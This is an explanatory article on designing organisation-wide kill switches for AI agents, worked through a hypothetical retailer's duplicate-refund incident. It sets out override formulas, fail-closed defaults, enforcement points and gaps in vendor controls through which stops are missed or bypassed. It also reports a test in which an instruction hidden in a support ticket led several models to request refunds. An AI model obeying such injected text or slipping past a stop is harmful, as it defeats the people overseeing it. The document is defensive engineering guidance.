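# Organisation-wide kill switches for AI systems: how they should work, and why they should suppress the system's own proposals for more autonomy

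## What an organisation-wide kill switch is

An organisation-wide kill switch is a single control that turns off all of an organisation's automated AI actions, however much freedom individual teams or users have given their own systems. Interest in such controls grew during 2026, as companies let AI agents handle payments, customer messages and software changes, and some agents took actions nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026 in response to several such incidents, and that formal guidance will replace it. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the advice's recommendations include an emergency shutdown capability to rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

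### How an agent turns text into action

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on the model's output. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names three components: the model, the tools it can call, and the instructions for how the agent should behave. Some tools only fetch information, such as records from a transaction database. Others take actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer's record. The guide mentions approving refunds as one kind of work that suits an agent.

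The model cannot carry out operations itself, so it requests them from the organisation's program. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the exchange. The program sends the model a message, a list of the available tools and the format for requesting each one. The model returns a structured request, which might name a refund tool, an order number and an amount of £38. The program reads the request and runs the operation, using credentials (the passwords and keys that a bank or database accepts) that need not be given to the model. It then passes the result back to the model, which either requests another operation or produces a final answer.

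A model's request therefore has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, and that software can block it. Stephen Bigelow, writing for TechTarget, accordingly places a kill switch in a separate layer of control outside the model's reasoning. But the software does not always belong to the organisation. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the customer usually sees it only when it is complete.

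An automated action is a change that the system makes in the world without a person carrying it out, such as a payment, an email or a deletion. A recommendation is output that a person may act on but changes nothing by itself. *AI's kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion piece for business readers, distinguishes between a tool that drafts an email to a supplier and one that is allowed to send it.

### A retailer with 40 agents

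A hypothetical retailer runs 40 agents. One pays refunds under £50 on its own and asks a person to approve larger ones. People have approved its last 50 larger refunds without correction, so it is about to propose paying refunds of up to £200 on its own. Another agent changes 2,000 prices every night on a schedule, without anyone approving the individual changes.

The head of operations learns that customers are being refunded twice. The cause could be the refund agent, another agent that passes it the same return twice, or payment software that repeats a request. The head of operations uses the kill switch before finding out which it is.

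### Autonomy levels, and proposals to raise them

How much an agent may do without a person is its autonomy level. Four levels are enough to describe what a kill switch changes.

| Level | What the agent may do | With a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: it is off | Staff handle the request without it |
| 1 | Recommend only | It suggests an amount, and a member of staff makes the payment |
| 2 | Act after a person approves | It pays £120 once someone presses "approve" |
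| 3 | Act alone | It pays £38 and tells nobody beforehand |

Each level applies to a kind of action, so one agent can have several levels at once. The retailer's refund agent is at level 3 for refunds under £50 and at level 2 above that. At level 2, as OpenAI's developer documentation describes it, the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. A payment made after approval is still an automated action, because software makes it. A switch that forces all automated actions off therefore has to stop level 2 as well as level 3, and the "approve" button must do nothing while the stop is on.

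*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces scales like this one to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can anchor regulation. For agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the user's role: operator (who directs everything the agent does), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (who can only watch). The retailer's refund agent as a whole is at the fourth level, because it refers only a specified class of risky cases to a person. The five roles describe everyday work with an agent well, but they are awkward for describing a stop, because even at the lowest level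 the agent acts on command. A kill switch needs names for the conditions below that, in which the agent recommends but does not act, or is off altogether.

People normally decide whether to raise an agent's level, and sometimes the agent's own output prompts the decision. A self-proposed expansion of autonomy is a suggestion from the system that, if accepted, would let it do more without a person. At the retailer, it might be a small panel beside the queue of pending refunds with the text "The team has approved the last 50 refunds over £50 unchanged. Allow refunds of up to £200 without review?" and two buttons, "accept" and "not now".

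Panels roughly like this already exist. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has to ask before it runs certain commands outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it normally works in. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex may by default use such a request to propose a standing rule covering every command that begins with the same words. Once a user has put a command on the allowed list, Codex can skip the question in future runs. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested wording carefully before they accept it. This care is warranted because a rule can settle all later cases that match it, not only the current one. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a similar mechanism called a persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a pattern of operation once, and matching operations then go ahead without fresh approval. AWS finds these grants useful for genuinely routine work but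 notes that they shift the point at which human judgement applies. A manager who sets up a grant unprompted also expands the agent's autonomy, but that expansion is not self-proposed.

### One human action that overrides everything else

Factories had a working definition of an emergency stop long before anyone needed one for software. Two requirements from the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) apply to software almost unchanged: a single human action must start the stop, and the stop must "override all other functions and operations in all operating modes of the machine".

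For the retailer, the first requirement means that the head of operations takes one action instead of 40. The second means that no team's choice exempts its agent. The saved setting is the level a team or user has chosen, and the effective setting is the level that applies once every override is counted. During the stop, the refund agent's saved setting for small refunds can stay at 3, but its effective setting has to change.

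ISO also sets useful limits on this power. The override must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fire. The retailer's nearest equivalents are probably the fraud check that blocks suspicious payments and the log that records what each agent did. A stop that disabled them would leave staff with less protection and less information than they had at 13:59. A designer also may not offer an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, so the £50 threshold still has to be sensible. How abruptly a machine halts is a separate choice, covered by what the standard calls stop categories.

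The emergency-stop model only partly fits AI systems. ISO 13850 covers machinery, and it expects designers to decide how much each stop button controls by considering, among other things, the area an operator can see and whether a hazard can be seen, heard or smelled. Forty agents in a data centre give an operator no such cues. TechTarget's article finds no overarching design standard for AI kill switches.

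Some critics would drop the metaphor. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls it reductive to boil so many interconnected technologies down to one switch. Perez, a law professor, objects in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a switch is a technical artefact, whereas stopping is a legal and institutional practice that requires someone with the authority to stop the system and evidence that justifies doing so. Both objections are good reasons not to treat buying a switch as a complete solution. But they are compatible with the definition, which requires a single human action and allows that action to trigger a dozen mechanisms. The organisation will still have to agree on who may act.

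### Controls that share the name

Several products sold as "AI kill switches" stop individual agents rather than all of an organisation's AI systems. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes one that revokes a single agent's access and leaves every other agent running. The company's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that the lack of such precision is a main reason businesses hold back on AI. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* covers a rival product that also prevents a stopped agent from restarting on the affected computers, and mentions other products that suspend individual agents.

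When staff know which agent is at fault, it is better to stop only that agent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from the research centre CSET, points out that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption, and recommends that the decision-maker look for the least disruptive one that will halt the incident. But that requires knowing the cause. At 14:00 on Tuesday the head of operations can see a symptom with three or more possible causes, and the company is losing money while people investigate. ISO 13850 addresses the same problem in factories. Under the standard, a stop button normally stops the whole machine, but it can cover less where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or needlessly affect production. The areas that different buttons control may also overlap. By that logic the retailer should have both switches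 for individual agents and one for the whole organisation.

Spending and rate limits act automatically, whereas a person decides when to use a kill switch. TechTarget's article describes "circuit breakers" and "governors" that halt or restrict an agent when it crosses a threshold, such as a number of requests or a sum of money. They work even when nobody is awake, which is useful with an agent that changes prices at night. But they catch only what somebody thought to measure. Two refunds of £38 for the same pair of shoes each pass the £50 rule, and a cap on total refunds would trip only after the duplicates had added up. A person who sees the same name twice can use a kill switch straight away.

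Withdrawing a model from the market removes it for all its users. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages up to 1 July. A retailer whose agents depended on either model would have had no control over when it lost them or got them back. The retailer's own kill switch would halt its agents' actions while leaving the model available to every other customer.

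A state's power to halt the development of AI is the kind of kill switch furthest from the retailer's needs, though much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that the proposals before the US Congress address the developers of the most powerful systems, not the companies that use them. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that stopping a rogue system on a global scale would be almost impossible, while a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. That understates the difficulty for an ordinary business. Unplugging the retailer's servers would stop the duplicate refunds but might well close the online shop too, and the head of operations needs to stop the refunds while keeping the shop open.

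The retailer's Tuesday leaves two questions. The first is what it takes for one action at 14:00 to stop all 40 agents, including a pricing agent whose next run is hours away, and keep them stopped until people decide otherwise. The second is what a stopped system should still be able to recommend, and whether that should include the refund agent's proposal to pay up to £200 on its own. That proposal is by definition a recommendation, so a switch that blocks only automated actions would let the panel appear at 14:05, with its "accept" button, while staff are still counting the duplicates.

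## How one switch overrides every individual setting

At 13:59 on Tuesday the retailer's 40 agents work at different levels, because different people chose those levels for good reasons. One rule is enough to bring them all down at 14:00, provided the software applies it every time an agent tries to act:

effective level = min(agent setting, team setting, organisation ceiling)

"Min" means the smallest of the three numbers. The agent setting is the level someone saved for that agent and that kind of action, and the team setting is a limit a department saved for all its agents. The organisation ceiling is the highest level allowed anywhere in the company, which is normally 3 and drops to 1 while the stop is on.

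| Kind of action | Agent setting | Team setting | Effective at 13:59 (ceiling 3) | Effective at 14:01 (ceiling 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under £50 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Refunds of £50 and over | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nightly price changes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Emails to suppliers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stock forecasts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Replies to product reviews | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

No number a team enters can raise an agent's level above the ceiling. The pricing agent's level falls at 14:00, even though its next run is hours away. When the scheduled job starts that night, the software recalculates the level and gets 1, so the agent can list 2,000 proposed prices but cannot change any.

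The last row shows why the rule takes a minimum instead of setting every agent to 1. Suppose the customer service team switched off the review agent in August, after it apologised for a defect the product did not have. Setting every agent to 1 would turn it back on in the middle of an incident.

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, proposed a yes-or-no version of the same rule for its AI command-line tool. Under GitLab's *Admin Control for Duo CLI*, the tool is available only if three separate settings all permit it. When settings have only two values, taking the minimum is the same as joining the conditions with "and".

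### Whether an approved action may still go ahead

A payment the agent makes after a person approves it is still an automated action, so by definition the stop has to block it. A ceiling of 2 would let such payments through, and that would have real advantages. A person would look at every refund and might catch errors in the agent's judgement, and the refund desk would clear its queue much faster than by typing in payments.

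On Tuesday, however, nobody knows where the fault is. If the payment software repeats requests, approving a £120 refund once sends out £240, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong. Reviewers are an uncertain safeguard anyway, because fifty approvals in a row without a correction may mean that the agent is good or that people have stopped reading.

Vendors also use "approval" for arrangements in which a person doesn't approve each action. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which manages cloud systems, lets an administrator attach an "ask" rule to any of its tools. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, the agent then waits for a person's approval in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode it approves the request automatically. Any user can also add an "allow" rule that overrides "ask" for a single conversation. A ceiling of 2 built from rules like these would still let some agents act without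 a person's approval.

A ceiling of 1 rules out the 40 agents as a continuing cause of duplicate refunds, so if duplicates still appear at 14:30, staff know to look at the payment software. The ceiling does not repair that software, so refunds that staff key in through it may go out twice too. A ceiling of 1 also slows refunds. A ceiling of 0 would slow them further, because staff would lose the suggested amounts that help them clear the queue by hand.

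The retailer could still offer an "approvals only" control at level 2, for days when staff know that one agent's judgement is the problem. It should have a different name and button from the stop, so that nobody confuses the two.

### Why the stop needs its own flag

Programming a stop to overwrite every agent's saved setting with a 1 works at first but causes problems later.

Stopping every agent by overwriting its individual setting destroys the record of what people had chosen, so ending the stop means reconstructing 40 agents' settings from backups or memory. GitLab's AI features, called Duo, have a related problem when they are switched back on. According to GitLab's developer documentation, when an administrator turns certain Duo settings back on for a whole installation, the software changes the setting of every group and project to "on", including those that had chosen "off". At the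 retailer, this would restart the review agent that customer service had switched off in August.

Overwriting individual settings also lets any later write undo the stop for that agent. At 14:20 the refunds team leader, who has not heard about the incident, notices that the agent is at 1 and moves it back to 3. At 02:00, just before the pricing agent starts, a deployment script reapplies the company's standard configuration, which sets pricing to 3. Neither the team leader nor the script's author meant to defeat the stop.

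A separate flag avoids both problems. It is a single stored on/off value that sets the ceiling and changes nothing else. The 14:20 and 02:00 writes still succeed, but they alter only saved settings, and the effective level stays at 1. The script needs permission to write settings but should not have permission to write the flag.

GitLab's override itself is closer to this design. One field stores whether Duo is on, and another stores whether lower levels may change that. The second field is unlocked under "Off by default", so any group or project can turn Duo back on, and locked under "Always off". The company's planning issue *Admin-locked “Always off”/"Always on"Duo/DAP availability for selected subgroups* uses the phrase "kill switch, non-overrideable" only for "Always off".

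Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has controls that suspend people's saved choices without erasing them. *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that while a policy against automatic approval is in force, the editor does not apply approvals that developers had already saved. When an administrator removes a company-wide default model, new conversations can use each person's saved preference again.

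Staff should be able to see both the saved and effective autonomy levels, for instance as "saved 3, effective 1, organisation stop". Otherwise a team leader who raises the level during a stop will conclude that the setting is broken and look for a way round it. GitLab shows a group's owners a message when a parent group has locked a feature.

### Ways the override fails

Teams ask for exceptions in quiet periods and forget about them. In *Hierarchy of auto-run permissions is unclear*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor describes setting the agent to ask every time, then adding one tool to an allow list. Cursor stopped asking about that tool. Azure SRE Agent allows something similar by design. Its administrators can write hooks, which are scripts that judge each tool call, and a hook that returns "allow" overrides even an organisation-wide "deny". Microsoft restricts hooks to administrators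 and logs every override, but an old hook that returns "allow" would still let calls through during a stop.

The formula allows no exceptions. The ceiling never applied to the retailer's fraud check, which blocks payments but never makes them, so the check keeps running.

**Agents created after the stop.** A stop that works through a list at 14:00 covers only the 40 agents on the list at that time. If a developer deploys a 41st at 15:00, it starts at whatever level its creator chose. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* documents a comparable gap. A company can enable GitHub's cloud agent for all its organisations with a certain property, such as a region, but GitHub checks the property only once, when an administrator configures the policy. An organisation that loses the property later keeps the agent. GitLab's *Admin Control to Disable Custom Agents and Custom Flows*, a request for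 a "kill-switch" over customer-built agents, describes the right coverage, in which nobody may create new agents and those already enabled stop working. Under the formula, a new agent needs no special treatment because the ceiling applies to anything that tries to act.

**Cached settings.** Programs often keep a local copy of their settings, so a stop can reach them late. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fetches a company's central settings when it starts and then checks for changes every hour, according to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*. A session that last checked at 13:59 would receive the stop at 14:59. If the refund agent had the same schedule and paid one refund a minute, it could make about 60 more payments. Hooks are a poor way to deliver a stop because they can take even longer. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* warns that in an interactive session,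 a new hook waits until the developer accepts it in a dialog.

Letting the most specific setting win produces the opposite of the intended result in a stop, though it suits fonts and colours, where people should get what they chose. *AI policies*, from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, specifies that a custom value for a user or group overrides the organisation's default, even if the custom value is less restrictive. A setting also stops following the default once someone gives it its own value, even one identical to the default. An administrator who changed the default to "off" would therefore miss every group whose setting had been given its own value.

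A control panel can report a stop that never took effect. In *Auto-Run Org-Wide settings do not save*, a bug report from 2025, a Cursor administrator describes turning off automatic running for a whole organisation. The server returned a success code, but the next reading showed the setting still on. This is one person's report about an old version, but it is a good reason for the retailer's control panel to read back each agent's effective level as well as confirm the request. Even a correct reading has limits. Microsoft cautions that a delivered value does not establish that every program running agents enforces it in the same way.

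### When the signal is missing

Suppose the refund agent tries to make a payment at 14:30, but the software cannot read the flag because the network is down or the database has crashed. The software fails open if it carries on anyway, and fails closed if it treats the unreadable flag as an order to stop by using a ceiling of 1 in the formula.

Two principles of access control favour failing closed. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses anything that nobody has expressly permitted. Under "deny overrides allow", one refusal outweighs any number of permissions, regardless of the order in which the software reads them. Taking the minimum extends this second principle from yes and no to four levels. SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, an access-control vendor's manual, describes software that applies both principles when an error prevents it from evaluating a rule's conditions. The software skips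 the rule if it would have allowed the action, but still enforces it if it would have denied the action.

Programmers can easily get this wrong because many functions that find a minimum skip missing entries, so the minimum of 3, 3 and nothing comes out as 3. GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance* describes a fault of this kind in the company's own permission tokens, the signed data that carries an administrator's rules to the agent. The software treated an empty policy as "no ceiling", and GitLab's engineers changed it to fail closed.

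Errors and absences also need separate attention. Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools at all if a persistent error prevents the software from working out the rules. If nobody has configured a rule at any level, however, the tool defaults to "Always Allow". (The same page also lists a default of "Always Ask" for tools that write or delete, so an administrator should test which one applies.)

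Failing closed reduces availability. By default, Claude Code uses its last saved copy of the central settings if it cannot fetch new ones, or runs without them if it has never had a copy. An administrator can require a fresh copy at startup, but Anthropic warns that users then cannot start the program while its server is unreachable. For the retailer, a flag service that works 99.9% of the time would be down for nearly nine hours a year, and all 40 agents would stop for those hours even though nobody had decided to stop them. At 99.99%, the service would be down for about 53 minutes a year.

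Outages and emergencies are often linked, which undermines the argument that failing open does less harm. A faulty network can make the flag unreadable and also make payment software repeat requests that seem to have failed. The retailer would then lose its switch during the kind of incident it needs the switch for. An attacker could also disable the switch by cutting off the flag service.

To limit disruption, the payment software may rely on a reading of "not stopped" for a short time, say 30 seconds, after which it must get a new reading or treat the stop as on. Brief interruptions then do no harm, and a real stop takes effect within 30 seconds at worst. A longer expiry time tolerates longer outages but can delay the stop by the same amount. The retailer might choose 30 seconds for refunds and, if it ever lets the stock-forecasting agent place orders, several minutes for that agent.

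Using a switch can cause an outage too. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was deploying a fix for a security flaw that caused errors in an internal testing tool. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* recounts that staff disabled the tool with a global kill switch, which triggered a bug and produced server errors across Cloudflare's network. The engineers had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied the switch to that type of rule, according to the company's account quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025).

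The formula offers some protection against this kind of surprise because the retailer's software runs the same minimum calculation for every action, every day, and the stop changes only one number in it. A stop written as a separate routine would run for the first time during an emergency.

### What current products allow

Some administrators have no team-wide control. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, a thread on Cursor's forum, William_MacDonald asked how to prevent everyone in his company from using agents. Someone, apparently a member of Cursor's staff, replied that each developer could choose "Ask Every Time", but that only the Enterprise plan let administrators enforce the choice centrally. The exchange is undated, so a buyer should check whether the cheaper plan still lacks the control.

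According to their manuals, central controls differ in which setting wins when an administrator turns agents off for the whole organisation but a team has saved "on". *Organization-Wide AI Toggle* describes a switch in Raycast, a launcher app for computers, that blocks all AI requests for every member, even those who also belong to another organisation where AI is on. In contrast, the general rule for combining team and group settings on Cursor's Enterprise plan is "most permissive wins", according to *Organization Groups*.

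| Product and control | What a lower level can do | Gap or limit in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Raycast, AI toggle | Nothing | Not yet supported on Windows or in version 2 for Mac |
| GitLab, "Always off" | Nothing | On GitLab.com, members can still use Duo in other groups' projects |
| GitLab, tool rules | Match or tighten | Still in beta |
| Anthropic, managed settings | Tighten some settings | Settings from the web console do not reach sessions in Cowork, a related product |
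| GitHub, enterprise policy | Nothing, once the enterprise has set it | Other companies' agents need a separate policy |
| Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent's global "deny" | Nothing | An administrator's hook can override it |
| JetBrains, default policy | Tighten or loosen | Custom values do not follow later changes to the default |
| Cursor, group settings | Loosen, for most settings | A stricter group limit has no effect on a looser team setting |

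Cursor's permissive rule makes sense for granting access, because a company can keep strict settings for everyone and give more freedom to one pilot group at a time. But an administrator who responded to an incident by creating a group called "everyone" with all the strictest settings would achieve almost nothing. Stopping access requires the opposite rule, in which the strictest setting wins, so a product that offers only the permissive rule cannot provide a kill switch.

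When a company leaves a policy to its organisations, and someone holds licences from two whose settings conflict, GitHub generally applies the less restrictive setting. This includes the settings for the cloud agent, agent mode in code editors and the command-line tool. GitHub applies the stricter setting only for a few features it considers more sensitive, such as access to usage metrics. This is the wrong way round for a kill switch, because the looser rule governs the features that take actions. A company can avoid the problem by setting the policy at enterprise level, where no organisation can override it.

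According to JetBrains' manual, custom policies can loosen the default policy, but when two custom policies conflict over access, the more restrictive value applies. An administrator could therefore override looser ones by preparing a custom policy that disables every agent and assigning it to all users and groups when needed. People who joined during the stop might escape it, because JetBrains assigns only the default policy automatically.

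Even a rule that combines settings correctly governs only the software that checks it. One published copy of GitLab's manual lists as a known issue that the tool rules have no effect on agents that run on its build servers. The *Admin Controls* for Zed, a code editor, do not cover outside agents or models that members run on their own machines. VS Code has a policy that removes the "Agent" option but leaves a question-and-answer mode available, which sounds much like a ceiling of 1. According to Microsoft's manual, however, the policy is not a blanket restriction, because developers can still start agent sessions by another route.

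Raycast's toggle and GitLab's "Always off" are the strictest of these controls, and both switch the AI features off completely, so staff cannot keep an agent that suggests refunds but cannot pay them. A retailer with 40 agents from several vendors would also have to find and use each vendor's control separately. Its own flag therefore has to take effect at a point that every agent's actions pass through.

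## Where the stop has to take effect, and how to test it

The flag that the head of operations sets at 14:00 stops a refund only if software reads the flag and blocks the refund. An enforcement point is a place outside the model where software can do this, and a refund passes through several on its way to the customer's bank.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the level at which they intervene, from chips and buildings to the software through which AI systems act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the AI system's developer or owner. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad: a network engineer can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. The briefing is written for policymakers, but a company also needs to know who controls each switch and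 what else would stop if it were used.

| Enforcement point | What it does | Who probably controls it at the retailer | What else a stop there disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Starts jobs at set times | IT operations | Backups and reports, if the whole scheduler stops |
| Orchestrator | Runs an agent's steps and calls the model | The team that built the agent, or a vendor | The agent's recommendations |
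| Tool gateway | Passes agents' requests to payment, email and stock systems | The team that runs shared software | Little apart from automated actions |
| Credential service | Issues the keys those systems accept | The security team | Anything else that uses the same keys |
| Network | Carries traffic between systems | The network team or a cloud provider | Possibly the online shop |
| Compute | Runs the programs | IT operations, a cloud provider or the model's developer | Everything else on the same machines |

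### From the scheduler to the power supply

A block at the scheduler keeps the pricing agent from starting that night, but it does not stop the refund agent, which starts when a customer returns something. A price run that began at 13:55 would also continue, because a scheduler normally does not control a job once it is running.

The orchestrator can interrupt a running agent, and most agent frameworks include a "cancel" function for this. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs used no model, so any failure came from the framework, and they logged when each action took effect. In all five Python frameworks, an action running on a separate worker thread (a common arrangement for slow operations) still took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

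Pausing for approval had a similar gap. When an agent requested two actions in one step and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. Khan found this in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. When live models used LangGraph on tasks chosen to provoke the fault, an action that should have waited took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault should be rarer in daily use. LangGraph also has another fault that would produce exactly what the retailer saw. If a step makes a payment and then pauses for approval, the whole step runs again once someone approves, and the payment goes out twice.

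A tool gateway is a program that receives every agent's requests and passes them on to the systems that carry them out. Khan built such a gate outside the frameworks and repeated the 1,200 runs with every action routed through it. No action took effect during a pause, and the gate added about a millisecond to each change, though Khan was evaluating his own product. The design has a clear advantage for the retailer because a gateway can block payments and still allow lookups. The refund agent can then read an order and suggest an amount, as a ceiling of 1 requires.

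The gate works only if every path to an action runs through it, a condition that Khan calls complete mediation. A script with its own key to the payment system bypasses it, as do tools that run on a vendor's servers and tools labelled "read only" that also change records.

Withdrawing credentials blocks the script, because the payment system rejects its key. But work that a task has already handed off can continue after its key is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that successfully cancels a task, revokes its access token (a temporary key) and sees the program exit. By then a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker program on another company's computers reads the message and acts on it. The paper proposes a "fence", a rule at the receiving system that rejects anything resting on the withdrawn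 authority. In its small test suite, the runs that relied on cancellation alone let a late action through, as did one that withdrew the authority without a fence. The runs that withdrew the authority and used a fence blocked it.

A network block stops requests regardless of which key they use, but the retailer's checkout probably shares the refund agent's connection to the payment company, so the block would stop checkout payments too. It also misses agents that run in a vendor's cloud and don't use the retailer's network.

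*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, and puts cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and the most costly. It can also fail. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Shutting down the model may miss copies running on infrastructure the developer does not control. The paper concerns the powers of US authorities. A retailer that rents its servers can at least switch those off, but its more likely problem is hosting software that restarts any program it finds stopped.

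Cutting off one model may not stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that the software around a model can switch to another provider's model and carry on. Companies have good reason to set this up, because it protects them from outages.

The gateway should be the retailer's main enforcement point. The credential service and the payment system should also check the flag, to catch anything that bypasses the gateway. Checks in the scheduler and orchestrator mostly prevent pointless work. The network team should have a way ready to cut off only the agents' servers if the other points fail.

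### Why an instruction to the model is not an enforcement point

The simplest stop would be a message telling all 40 agents to stop making payments. But a model receives the message only when its program next calls it, and by then the payments it has already requested may have gone through.

Compliance also varies from run to run. In 20 of 100 runs of one of Khan's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the preliminary lookups and then stopped before the consequential step. Khan calls this behaviour useful but "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee". An enforcement point has to work whether or not the model complies.

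The refund agent also reads text from strangers, and a customer's email could claim that the stop instruction no longer applies. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and counted how often each model requested the refund alongside its routine lookups. GPT-4o, by then an old model, did so in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The external gate released none of these refunds, because its rule did not depend on the reason for the request.

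Telling the agents about the stop is still useful. An agent informed that payments are off can tell customers to expect a delay, and it might not keep retrying requests that the gateway will block.

### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and unlisted agents

An agent can start other agents and give them part of its work. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent that emails couriers about missing parcels, and the sub-agent has its own key to the email system. If the refund agent's key is withdrawn, the sub-agent will keep sending emails.

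*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through private law, cites the observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. It proposes that cancelling one credential should invalidate all those derived from it. This requires a record of which credential came from which. A copied credential keeps working until the system that accepts it receives notice of the revocation.

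Revocation can also remove too much access. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that an agent should have an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If the refund agent uses a team member's login, cancelling that login also locks out the team member, who should be paying refunds by hand.

Agents can also leave behind things that act later. Zhu and Wang list timers, scheduled jobs, retry records and webhooks (addresses another system calls when something happens). The retailer's control panel might correctly show no agent running at 14:05, yet a scheduled script could still change 2,000 prices at 02:00. If the script goes through the gateway, the ceiling applies to it. If it writes straight to the price database with a stored password, the stop has to take effect at the database.

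Some agents will be missing from the retailer's records. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says of shutting down AI across a country, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." A single company has an easier task, and Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, which sells digital identity products, advises it to start by listing all its agents. For each agent, the retailer's list should give its owner, tools and credentials, where it runs, any schedule, and the enforcement point that covers it.

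Asking each team for a list of its agents will miss any that people have forgotten. The retailer can check the lists against the keys its credential service has issued, the gateway's logs and the invoices from model providers. A monthly charge that matches no listed agent probably comes from an unlisted one.

The stop still covers an unlisted agent's payments if the payment system accepts automated requests only from the gateway.

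### How many refunds go out after the stop

The refund agent pays 12 refunds a minute on a busy Tuesday. The most refunds it can pay after the stop is this rate multiplied by the longest time an enforcement point takes to respond.

| How the stop reaches the refund agent | Longest delay | Most refunds after 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway checks the flag every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 |
| The gateway checks every 30 seconds, from a copy that is up to 10 seconds old | 40 seconds | 8 |
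| A 5-minute access token expires | 5 minutes | 60 |
| A 60-minute access token expires | 60 minutes | 720 |

If the stop comes at a random moment in the cycle, about half as many refunds go out on average, or three with the 30-second check and 360 with the 60-minute token. The agent pays only refunds under £50 on its own, so the worst cases total just under £300 and £36,000. Many of these refunds would be genuine, so the loss would be smaller.

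Delays add up when one step waits for another, as with the ageing copy of the flag. When a request has to pass two independent checks, the delay is that of the faster check. A refund that needs both the gateway and a valid token stops within 30 seconds, however long the token lasts. The 720-second delay applies to an agent that holds a token and bypasses the gateway, which is why complete mediation matters so much.

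Token expiry won't stop an agent that can renew its token, so the credential service also has to check the flag and issue no new tokens for automated actions while the stop is on. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay, with the same trade-off against outages as the flag's expiry time.

### What products called kill switches do

Okta, which manages logins and permissions for companies, uses the name "kill switch" for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. At the retailer, an administrator who forgot to revoke a 60-minute token could allow the full 720 refunds. Disabling all three items for each of 40 agents could take up to 120 steps. Okta plans automatic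 triggers, but its support page advises companies that need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic but slow control, meant to keep customers from paying for repeated runs that achieve nothing. It monitors triggers, the rules that start an agent when a record meets some condition. Once a day, a program checks whether the same records keep starting the same agent. The default threshold for a breach is at least 25 records that have each done so five times within 24 hours. By default, the control only sends warnings. In its strictest mode, it sends warnings on the first two days of a breach and turns off the trigger on the third.

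This is a sensible way to limit wasted usage, but it would not help on Tuesday, because an order refunded twice falls short of the threshold of five, however many such orders there are. Even if the orders did reach the threshold, a refund agent making 12 payments a minute round the clock would make 17,280 a day while the warnings went out.

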